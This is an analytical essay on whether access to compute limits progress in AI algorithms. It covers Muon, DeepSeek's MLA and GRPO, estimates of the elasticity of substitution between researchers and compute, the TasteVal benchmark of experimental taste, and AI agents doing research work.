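Muon is an alternative to AdamW, the variant of Adam usually used to train language models. Both algorithms keep a running average of recent changes, called momentum, to smooth out the noise from individual batches of text. For one layer of connections, the momentum is a matrix that can be broken down into directions of change, each with a strength called a singular value. A few strong directions usually dominate. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal, so the layer also learns from the weak directions.

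Calculating the singular values exactly would be slow, so Muon applies a polynomial to the matrix several times, which pushes its singular values towards 1. The simplest version replaces each singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

Keller Jordan and a few collaborators introduced the training algorithm Muon in 2024. They developed it in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100s, where each run took less than an hour. Discovering the method did not require a large company, but someone still had to test whether it worked in large models. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of training algorithms, warns that a method that helps small models may lose its advantage at billions of parameters.

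Much of the evidence that Muon works at large scale came from China. *MuonBP* (2025) cites a successful run with Kimi, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek used it for V4 in 2026. Ho counts Zhipu as compute-poor, so even the large-scale evidence did not depend entirely on the richest labs.

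Large runs also raised a new engineering problem, because Muon needs the whole matrix and a large model's matrices are spread over many chips. The chips must exchange their parts before each update. *MuonBP* does the full calculation only every fifth step and works on the separate parts in between, which reduces communication fivefold with about the same learning performance.

The size of Muon's advantage over AdamW depends on what one measures. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites a 2025 result that Muon is twice as compute-efficient. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (October 2026) compared the two on two language models and two image models. Muon had the lower error in all 20 comparisons with equal data. With equal training time, it won only on images, because its extra calculations took over half of the training time. Randomly chosen settings also hurt Muon's performance more than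 AdamW's. These tests used a standard version of Muon, and its overhead should matter less in large runs, where each update covers more text. Still, a lab that adopted Muon after reading only about its data efficiency might be disappointed.

### DeepSeek's MLA and GRPO

Two of DeepSeek's innovations from 2024 reduce the memory or the extra networks that a model needs.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) saves memory when a model generates text. A model ordinarily stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and in a long conversation these can fill much of a chip's memory. MLA stores a shorter list of numbers for each token and recovers the keys and values from it. The chip can then handle longer texts or more users.

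Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) simplifies reinforcement learning. To judge whether an attempt was better than expected, the standard method trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO has the model try each problem several times and compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

DeepSeek introduced GRPO on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and later used it for R1. GRPO gives each attempt at a problem an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and each success earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the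 others less likely, without a second network.

Barnett estimates that the experiments behind MLA used 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 250 times as much as those behind FlashAttention and 3,900 times as much as those behind the Transformer. At the prices used above, they would cost around $350,000, which is little for an AI company but more than most university groups could have paid.

DeepSeek had far more hardware than a university group. It reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the American export controls. Together these equal roughly 5,000 H100s. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, judging by Epoch AI's figures for its later growth. DeepSeek may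 therefore have had between a twentieth and half of what OpenAI had at that time, shortly before DeepSeek released MLA.

### Cheap experiments and poor institutions

The table lists the published experiments behind each idea and the organisations that showed it could work in a large or widely used system.

| Idea | Origin | Published experiments | Proof at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | University of Toronto | Two gaming cards, up to 6 days per run | The same team, in the ImageNet contest |
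| Transformer (2017) | Google | Eight P100s, 4 × 10^19 FLOP | Google, OpenAI |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Mostly Stanford | Eight A100s, 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | Meta |
| DPO (2023) | Stanford | Models of up to 6 billion parameters | Meta |
| Muon (2024) | Small group of collaborators | Eight H100s | Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek |
| MLA (2024) | DeepSeek | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | DeepSeek |
| GRPO (2024) | DeepSeek | Model with 7 billion parameters | DeepSeek |

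AlexNet, FlashAttention, DPO and Muon came from people outside the large AI companies. Testing the Transformer took only a small amount of compute, but the people who had the idea also had Google's salaries, software and colleagues. DeepSeek's methods came from a company that had less compute than its American rivals but could run experiments that a university could not.

It is fairer to compare each experiment with the largest training runs of its own time, because all old experiments look tiny next to modern hardware. By that standard, AlexNet was near the frontier. The Transformer used between a third and a fiftieth as much compute as the best translation systems it beat, and FlashAttention used about a thousandth as much as Chinchilla. The experiments for MLA used about a 250th of the compute that Epoch AI tentatively attributes to OpenAI's o1, released later in 2024. The gap between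 a useful experiment and a frontier training run was therefore wider in the more recent cases than in 2012.

### Sutskever's case for smaller budgets

In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 25 November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's inventors, used this history to argue that research does not need the largest budgets. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, when he left and started Safe Superintelligence (SSI).

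Sutskever thinks research needs both ideas and the means to test them, and either can be scarce. In the 1990s researchers had good ideas, but their computers allowed only small demonstrations that convinced nobody. Compute has since grown so much that researchers may not need much more of it to prove an idea. He noted that AlexNet used two GPUs and that no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64, which he compared to about two of today's GPUs. If anything, that comparison overstates the compute used, because by Barnett's figures 64 P100s have less capacity than one H100, and the paper mentions only eight P100s.

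Sutskever thinks ideas are now scarcer than compute. He said the success of scaling led everyone to do the same thing between about 2020 and 2025, and there are now "more companies than ideas". He thinks a lab that pursues a different idea would not need the maximum scale to prove it. He conceded that more compute helps to build the best system, especially when all companies follow the same approach.

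Patel objected that the Transformer did not become famous immediately, and that researchers adopted it as they saw it work at larger and larger scales. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next Transformer. Sutskever replied that SSI's research budget is closer to its rivals' than it looks. SSI had raised $3 billion, he said, and larger companies spend much of their money on serving users, sales staff and product features. When Patel noted that OpenAI reportedly spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, Sutskever said that OpenAI divides this among many products and lines of research.

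The figures partly support him. If SSI spent all of its $3 billion on compute, evenly over three years, it would have $1 billion a year. That is about an eighth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2025, but only a sixteenth of its total compute spending. Budgets are growing quickly, though. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on R&D compute in the first half of 2026, and at that rate SSI would have less than a tenth as much, even before paying its staff.

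Sutskever needed investors and recruits to believe that a company of SSI's size could compete, and SSI had no published results to support the claim. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that little is known about the company beyond the money it has raised. His examples are more persuasive than his account of SSI because anyone can check them. They show that one experiment can reveal an important idea with little compute. They are less useful for answering Patel's question about the 50 ideas, because they include only ideas already known to have worked.

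### What the papers leave out

Barnett's estimates leave out failed attempts, earlier research and later tests, so they are lower bounds on the compute that researchers used. The discoveries might have required less compute than these estimates, since researchers with less of it might have used it more efficiently.

By his figures, which leave out the missing work, 21 of the 36 innovations took less than 2 × 10^21 FLOP. That number would fall to 15 if every project used ten times as much compute as its paper reports, and to 12 if every project used 100 times as much. Most of those 12 took a negligible number of operations, but some of these needed many chips.

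Unreported work hardly changes the conclusion about older ideas but could change it for recent ones. A hundred times the published compute would be 4 × 10^21 FLOP for the Transformer, which costs less than $10,000 on H800s at the prices above. For MLA, it would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $35 million, slightly more than MiniMax spent on final training runs in a year.

Ten times the published compute for all 36 innovations would cost about $33 million, and 100 times about $330 million. MiniMax's R&D budget for one year would cover the smaller amount but not the larger. The whole field took about a decade to find these innovations, so a single lab would need to be extraordinarily good at choosing experiments to match that output every year.

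Later tests matter more for some ideas than for others. Barnett marks 13 of the 36 as mathematically equivalent to what they replaced, as FlashAttention is. A lab must check that such a method runs quickly and reliably on its own chips, but it doesn't have to check that the model still learns well at larger scales. A new design or training algorithm has to go through the larger tests that precede a final run. A small team can leave those tests to the companies that adopt its idea, but a small company that wants to use the idea in its own best model has to pay for them or wait for someone else to publish the results.

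The innovations of closed labs are also missing. Barnett chose Meta and DeepSeek because they describe their models in detail, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the methods in their latest models. Those methods may have taken far more compute to develop than the published ones. Published ideas may have taken less compute on average simply because universities publish nearly everything and can run only small experiments.

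The successes are also hard to interpret because they come from a very large number of attempts. Thousands of small teams publish ideas about neural networks, and most of those ideas never reach a leading model. If each team has a one in a thousand chance of finding something as useful as FlashAttention, 5,000 teams would find about five such ideas, and a historian could list all five as successes achieved on eight chips. A company deciding how much compute to buy needs to know how a larger budget would change its own chances. These successes don't show that, though they do suggest that the company should read other people's papers carefully.

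### Where the notable ideas came from

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho responds to examples of key ideas from teams with little compute by pointing to notable ideas from compute-rich companies, such as scaling laws and reasoning models.

Barnett's catalogue gives Ho some support. Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations and universities produced seven. But in this small sample, the seven published by Google and DeepMind, which had some of the largest computing resources in the world, did not take noticeably larger experiments than the seven from universities. Six of the seven in each group took less than 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The exceptions were Chinchilla's scaling laws at DeepMind and a study of high-quality training data led by university researchers.

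The size of the published experiments therefore can't explain why Google produced as many of these ideas as all the universities combined. Google may have run far more unpublished experiments. It was also able to hire many of the best researchers and give them excellent software. The catalogue doesn't show which of these explanations is right. It may also overstate companies' share of the ideas because, as Barnett points out, developers tend to cite their own organisation's work. Five of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

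Successful researchers also move to richer companies. Google bought the start-up founded by AlexNet's inventors, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. Anything they discovered after moving counts as an innovation from a compute-rich company, even if they would have had the same idea at the University of Toronto.

Ho's strongest example is reasoning models, where a large compute budget helped in a way that the cost of the experiment does not capture. Reasoning training works only on a model that already solves some of the problems it is given, and few organisations had such a model when OpenAI developed o1. Sutskever may be right that the reasoning research was not especially compute-heavy, but OpenAI could do it early because it had already paid to train a suitable model. Small teams can study capable models once companies release them for anyone to download, as companies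 did before the DPO research. By then, the labs that trained the first such models have had time to find the most obvious improvements.

### Whether scarcity leads to efficient ideas

A shortage of compute might also push researchers towards ideas that use less of it, as Ho and Barnett both expect. Ho adds that a frontier lab may prefer familiar methods because a failed run costs it more. If they are right, cutting off a country's supply of chips would slow some kinds of research and speed up others.

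Scarce computing resources influenced AlexNet's design. The team split the network across two graphics cards, mainly because each had only 3 gigabytes of memory, and let the halves communicate only at certain layers. AlexNet also used a simple type of artificial neuron that outputs zero for any negative input. In one test, a network of these neurons reached a given accuracy six times faster than one with the traditional type. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks with traditional neurons. The simple neurons remained popular for years.

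DeepSeek's methods fit the same pattern, since MLA saves memory and GRPO removes a network. But large companies want to save compute too, and they save more money when they succeed. A method that made final training runs 10 per cent cheaper would have saved OpenAI about $48 million in 2024 and MiniMax about $3 million in its reporting year. Barnett's catalogue lists 16 innovations that make training cheaper or help to spread it over many chips. Ten came from American companies and none from China, although DeepSeek's contributions in other categories also save compute.

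The argument about risk is also weaker than it seems. A failed run that takes a tenth of a lab's annual budget does about as much harm to a large lab as to a small one. A large lab can also test a risky idea in a run that is small by its own standards, while a small lab may have to risk its next model to test it. The large lab may still be more cautious if it has many customers who expect steady improvement.

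A shortage of compute can even discourage bold ideas. Andrew Dai saw that researchers at Google who wanted more compute often chose short-term questions. They were competing for chips inside a company with an established product, where managers could judge a small improvement to Gemini more easily than a new direction. DeepSeek's founder controlled both the budget and the research agenda, so a shortage of chips may have had a different effect there.

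A proper test of how compute affects a lab's ideas would compare similar labs with different amounts of compute and count the efficient ideas each one found. The American export controls are hard to use as such a test because the labs with the most chips publish the least. For example, DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention (MLA), but outsiders don't know whether OpenAI or Google had already found something similar.

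## Whether better researchers can replace experiments

A lab short of compute can try to compensate with better researchers, who choose experiments more carefully, learn more from small tests and drop some bad ideas without testing them. If skill can replace experiments, a compute-rich lab's advantage in research is smaller than its budget suggests. Much of the work on this question comes from the debate over whether automated AI research could speed itself up without new chips. Automation would multiply research labour without adding experiment compute, so the outcome depends on how far labour can replace compute.

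### A formula for research effort

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine. The usual one in this debate is

F = [½ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where K is experiment compute, L is research labour and F is research effort, the amount of useful research they produce together. The halves give the two inputs equal weight, which is only the simplest choice. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a lab that keeps its costs as low as possible will raise its ratio of compute to labour by about σ per cent. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. At exactly 1, the formula becomes F = √(K × L).

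Suppose a lab starts with K = 1 and L = 1, so that F = 1, and then gets ten times the compute with the same researchers. If σ = 0.5, both exponents inside the brackets are −1, and effort rises to 1 ÷ (½ × 0.1 + ½), or about 1.8. Unlimited compute would reduce the first term to zero and only double effort, because the researchers cannot think of enough good experiments to use the extra chips. If σ = 2, effort rises to (½ × √10 + ½)², or about 4.3.

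| σ | Effort with ten times the compute | Effort with unlimited compute | Labour needed to make up for having a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit | 10 times as much |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit | 2.8 times as much |

When σ is low, extra chips achieve little unless the lab also hires researchers, and a lab with few chips cannot make up for the shortage by hiring. With σ = 0.5 and a tenth of the compute, even an unlimited number of researchers would produce only a fifth of the original effort.

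Doubling research effort can also produce less than twice the rate of algorithmic progress, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and new ideas may get harder to find.

### What labs' purchases suggest

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from what AI labs buy. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. If labs responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes.

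Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for years between 2014 and 2024. Their main regressions use 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, although the periods they list add up to 25. They took headcounts from the data company PitchBook and the price of compute from chip rental rates. They took average pay at DeepMind and, for three years, at OpenAI from financial statements, and filled in the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

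They then estimated σ in two ways. In the first, the input is raw compute. In the second, it is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is

E = x × K ÷ T,

where T is the lab's training compute and x allows for learning from smaller tests. If researchers can draw reliable conclusions from experiments a thousandth of the size of a frontier run, x is 1,000. As training runs grow, the same research compute pays for fewer of these experiments.

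With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. With near-frontier experiments as the input, the estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

The second estimate stayed near or below zero in all of Whitfill and Wu's checks, but the first moved a good deal.

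| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences on pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

With the different compute prices, the first estimate falls below 1, the line between substitutes and complements, though its margin of error includes values above 1. Whitfill and Wu still describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout.

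### Why the two estimates disagree

An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Over several years, the price of an operation falls to a tenth of what it was, while wages stay the same. The lab's training runs and its research compute both grow a thousandfold, and it hires ten times as many people.

Research compute per employee has risen 100-fold, while compute has become ten times cheaper relative to labour. Since 10² = 100, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, is 2. But a near-frontier experiment now takes a thousand times as many operations, each at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much relative to labour. The lab can run only as many of these experiments as before, which is a tenth as many per employee. If we count experiments instead of operations, a 100-fold rise in price has gone with a tenfold fall in quantity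 per employee, and since 100^0.5 = 10, σ is 0.5.

The choice between the two models therefore depends on whether research needs experiments close to the size of the final run. If small tests are informative enough, raw compute is the better measure. Whitfill and Wu say it is not obvious which model is correct.

Whitfill and Wu's data cannot settle the question either, because they had no yearly figures for research compute. They took the ratio of research to training compute from OpenAI's reported 2024 spending, which was one third, and applied it to every lab in every year. They call research compute the coarsest of their variables.

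The consequences become clear when one puts the assumption into their second equation, which is

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T.

Here H is headcount, w is the wage and r is the price of an operation. Replacing K with T/3 puts ln T on both sides, and collecting the terms gives

ln H = σ × ln(r × T/w) + constant.

Research compute no longer appears in the equation. The expression r × T/w is the cost of the lab's training runs measured in salaries, so σ can be identified only from headcount. The equation compares how fast labs hired with how fast their training runs became more expensive. It cannot show whether people replaced experiments, because the one-third assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. PitchBook's figures also do not separate researchers from the people labs hire to sell and maintain products.

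This equation requires the coefficient on ln T to equal 1 − σ, but Whitfill and Wu estimated that coefficient freely and took σ from the coefficient on relative wages alone. Had they imposed this constraint, σ would almost certainly have come out above zero, since headcounts and the cost of training runs both rose steeply, but it could still have been below 1. The second regression explains 98 per cent of the variation in its data, but this is less impressive than it sounds because training compute is on both sides.

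The first estimate has a related weakness. Because K is fixed at a third of T, "research compute per employee" in effect measures training compute per employee. Labs made their training runs larger for many reasons besides cheaper chips, including the scaling laws and the money investors offered them, but this growth can appear in the regression as an effect of prices.

A constant error in the ratio would only change the constant in each equation, but a ratio that changed over time would bias both results. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this in a footnote, and warn that the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

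### An estimate from spending shares

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used a simpler approach to estimate that a 1 per cent rise in experiment compute increases research effort by about 0.67 per cent.

They assume that a lab divides its research budget as well as it can, so the last dollar it spends on compute adds as much research effort as the last dollar it spends on salaries. If doubling both inputs also doubles effort, the elasticity of effort with respect to compute equals compute's share of the budget. OpenAI reportedly spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, which gives compute a share of 59 per cent. When Ho and Whitfill counted only research staff, added pay in shares and used a broader definition of R&D, they got about 75 per cent. The 0.67 is the average of the two shares.

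The result depends on how spending is counted. Epoch AI's adjustment for amortisation doubles the $1 billion, which raises the result of the simple calculation from 59 to 74 per cent. The result also depends on whether OpenAI could buy as much of each input as it wanted at the going price. The best researchers are scarce, and if an extra one would be worth much more than their salary, 0.67 is too high. Chips have also been scarce, which would make 0.67 too low.

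Even if the spending share is correct, it describes only the effect of small changes from the present budget. If the elasticity stayed at 0.67, ten times the compute would raise effort about 4.7 times, but it stays constant only if σ is 1. In the worked example, the elasticity begins at 0.5 for every value of σ. After compute has grown tenfold, it is 0.09 if σ is 0.5 and 0.76 if σ is 2. A lab can therefore use the spending share to estimate roughly what a few more chips are worth, but not what it would lose if it had only a tenth of its present chips.

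Ho and Whitfill think that randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing their innovations would give a better answer.

### Davidson's arguments and the replies

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, argues that compute limits AI research less than studies of other industries would suggest. Economists have estimated a σ of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. In the formula with equal weights, this would mean that unlimited researchers with fixed compute could speed up AI progress by at most about sixfold. Other estimates from the wider economy imply maximum speed-ups between about twofold and 100-fold.

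Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts anything below 30. Unlimited researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early and make every part of the software faster. A washing-machine factory has far fewer such opportunities. This is his judgement, formed partly by talking to AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

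He also questions whether the economic estimates apply over such a range. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automation might change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies reorganise their work to suit whichever input is plentiful. But if we can infer little from the data about extreme changes, σ could be either lower or higher for AI research than for manufacturing.

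He also argues that an experiment needs less compute as algorithms improve. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. The reply is that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and those runs keep growing.

Davidson has two answers. First, researchers may be able to learn enough from smaller and smaller tests. Second, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past ten years. If those experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

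The historical evidence is less decisive than it sounds. Estimates of past algorithmic progress are very uncertain, and some of the measured gains came from using the Transformer at larger scales, which requires no new discovery. Labs also got better at learning from small tests, which in Whitfill and Wu's terms raised x and would have offset some of the fall in K ÷ T. This improvement supports Davidson's first answer more than his second.

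Davidson points out that the usual formula is a "weakest link" model when σ is below 1, because progress stops if either input does. AI research may offer several routes to progress, such as collecting better data or improving the software that lets a model use tools, and a lab needs only one that works. Some routes also take compute, as synthetic data does, and those that need little could run out.

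His argument most relevant to the title question is about researcher quality, which production functions miss because they only count workers. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times faster, a larger gain than the worked example gives for ten times the compute at any of the three values of σ. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and labs with a lot of compute can afford to hire many of the best people.

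Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. He thinks that in that range compute would not slow automated research much until research labour had grown enormously. But under the same formula, a lab that starts with a tenth of another lab's compute needs ten times the research labour to make up for it if σ is 1, and about 80 times the labour if σ is 0.83.

### How much compute good judgement saves

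Better researchers may help in a different way than more researchers do. Someone who designs better experiments learns more from each unit of compute, so their skill multiplies experiment compute (K) rather than adding to research labor (L). *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this multiplier for AI models and human experts.

They call the skill experimental taste, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Their benchmark has eight research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The person or model being tested decides what to try but writes no experiment code. A separate AI coder, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment on one H100 and reports the result. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours in all.

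Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject, and the best attempt became the baseline. If a model needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score for which the best expert used 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier for OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was 0.07, so the best expert could match it with about 7 per cent of the chip time. o1 often settled on its first working solution and then only adjusted the settings. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. The coder and the chip were the same throughout, so better decisions alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 85 between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5.

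That is a large saving from judgement, but all eight problems suit small experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, reliable scoring on which an expert could do well with one H100 in 40 hours. An H100 running at full speed for that long performs about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a millionth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. The results cannot show whether good judgement would help a researcher recognise an idea that fails, or starts to work, only at a much larger scale.

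When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, two models' multipliers fell by about half. The sample was too small to rule out chance, but a real drop would matter because real research seldom has a perfect score to aim at.

The multiplier also measures time on a single chip. Reaching a result with half the chip time differs from reaching it in the same time with half the chips, because a researcher who runs experiments one after another can learn from each result before designing the next.

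Models' final scores have improved more slowly than how well they use compute. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results relative to the expert's, regardless of chip time used, have doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 of the models' submissions and found no component new to the research literature. The human experts did not produce one either. Most submissions from both models and experts combined or adjusted known methods, so TasteVal is better evidence about refining existing ideas than about discovering something as important as the Transformer.

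Humans still had some advantages. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much repeated runs varied, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another of Anthropic's models, rarely repeated a run. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, which made it harder to abandon an idea partway through.

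### The cost of thinking harder

The benchmark also gives a rough estimate of how much experiment compute can be replaced by more thinking. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, and it began to write down predictions and decide in advance when to stop a failing run. Its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

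If the gain is real, the model could have reached the same score in 29 hours of chip time instead of 40. At the $2.50 an hour Jaffe and Sherburn use for an H100, that saves about $27. The extra thinking cost roughly $140 per attempt, judging by their cost comparisons, so running more experiments would have been cheaper at this scale.

But if a frontier lab ran the same experiment on 1,000 chips, the same proportional saving would be worth about $27,000, while the thinking might cost little more than before. Careful thought should therefore replace more compute when experiments are large, provided that researchers can predict the results of large experiments as well as those of small ones.

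An attempt by a human expert in this test cost $9,123 on average, mostly in pay at $119 an hour, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. Chip time made up at most $100 of the expert's cost, or about 1 per cent. Large labs spend more of their research budgets on compute than on salaries, so saving chip time is much more valuable to them than it was to Jaffe and Sherburn's experts.

### When more compute does not help

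Faster chips help only researchers who know how to use them. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three AI agents a research topic and let them choose a question, run experiments and write a paper. The agents produced 117 papers on 13 topics in computer science. Zhang and colleagues judged that none was good enough for a leading conference, mainly because the experiments were poor. About half the papers rested on too little evidence, such as one small dataset or a single run.

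The team then reran one agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, on the eight topics that needed graphics chips, using H100s instead of slower A6000s. Its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 on a 0-to-10 scale. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent was held back by its experimental design, not by a shortage of compute.

The drop itself means little, because each average covers 24 papers and AI reviewers gave the scores. If the scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.85, as Codex's did under another AI reviewer, a difference of 0.25 is about what chance would produce. The paper also describes the hardware inconsistently, as one H100 in the set-up and eight in the results.

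Still, the lack of clear improvement is what we would expect if the agent did not use the compute it already had. Codex planned fewer than six experiments per paper on average and often presented its work as a pilot study, problems that better chips do not fix. The result applies to one agent at one level of skill, and a better designer of experiments might have benefited from the same chips.

### What researchers would trade

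An OpenAI survey asked researchers how much of their team's compute and, separately, how much of its headcount they would give up to keep coding agents. The median answers were 30 per cent of compute and 40 per cent of headcount. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, puts the number of respondents at 101.

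Together, the two answers allow a rough check on Ho and Whitfill's estimate. Suppose σ is 1 and effort is proportional to K^a × L^(1 − a). If losing 30 per cent of compute does as much damage as losing 40 per cent of the staff, then

0.7^a = 0.6^(1 − a),

which gives a = 0.59. This is the same as compute's share in the simple version of their calculation. In the same model, losing 30 per cent of the compute cuts effort by about 19 per cent, so agents worth that sacrifice must raise effort by about 23 per cent.

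The match could be a coincidence. The trade was hypothetical, people answered the two questions separately, and a researcher may not know how much the team's work would suffer. The answers also concern moderate losses, and someone willing to give up 30 per cent of a large compute budget might refuse to give up 90 per cent, whatever they were offered in return.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). If agents mainly replaced experiments with better planning, that number would be expected to fall. Agents make experiments easier to set up, so extra labour may increase a lab's demand for compute. But OpenAI's compute supply also grew over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase was due to agents.

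### Compute as a source of research labour

Labs now get some of their research labour from AI agents running on chips, where until recently they used chips for experiments and paid salaries for labour. The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth about $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, up from just over $600 in mid-August. That would pay for about 20 hours of work by one of Jaffe and Sherburn's experts, at $119 an hour. The heaviest tenth of users reached $23,000 a day or more.

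List prices overstate what the agents cost OpenAI to run. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $7 for every dollar of compute it used to serve customers. If OpenAI's margin is similar, $2,400 of agent use costs it about $350 in compute, which could instead rent six H100s for 24 hours of experiments.

Whitfill and Wu write the new supply of labour as

L = H + A × K_inf ÷ c,

where K_inf is the compute a lab spends on running AI researchers, A is the efficiency of its algorithms and c is the compute one AI researcher needs. The formula assumes an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. In such a case, σ would matter much less to a comparison between labs. If AI systems did all the research, a lab with ten times the compute could run ten times the experiments and ten times the researchers. The production function would then give it ten times the effort, whatever the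 value of σ. A small lab could no longer count on people to offset its shortage of chips, because its rival would have more of both.

Current agents fall far short of that assumption. At OpenAI, they succeeded without help in 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs but only 35 per cent of assignments to launch them. They completed nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. In its September report, OpenAI also expected overall progress to lag behind measures such as the number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

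In some ways, agents already compare well with junior colleagues. In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with its newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). But when OpenAI asked where GPT-6 Astra's main ideas came from, its pre-training researchers credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the central idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

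## Whether an algorithmic lead lasts long enough to compound

A lab that runs more experiments should find better algorithms and use them to train better models. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute, including compute for further experiments. If each cycle puts the lab further ahead, a modest lead in hardware can grow into a large lead in algorithms. Rivals can weaken this effect by learning the lab's findings early enough to use them too.

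### The loop and a two-lab example

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities of its links. In an invented example, 1 per cent more experiment compute eventually makes a lab's algorithms 0.6 per cent more efficient, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises its revenue by 0.5 per cent, and its compute grows in proportion to its revenue. The product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.3. A lab that starts with 10 per cent more compute than its rival gains about another 3 per cent from the first turn of the loop, 0.9 per cent from the second and less each time after that, so its lead levels off at about 14 per cent. If the product were above 1, each turn would add more than the one before, and the lead would keep growing.

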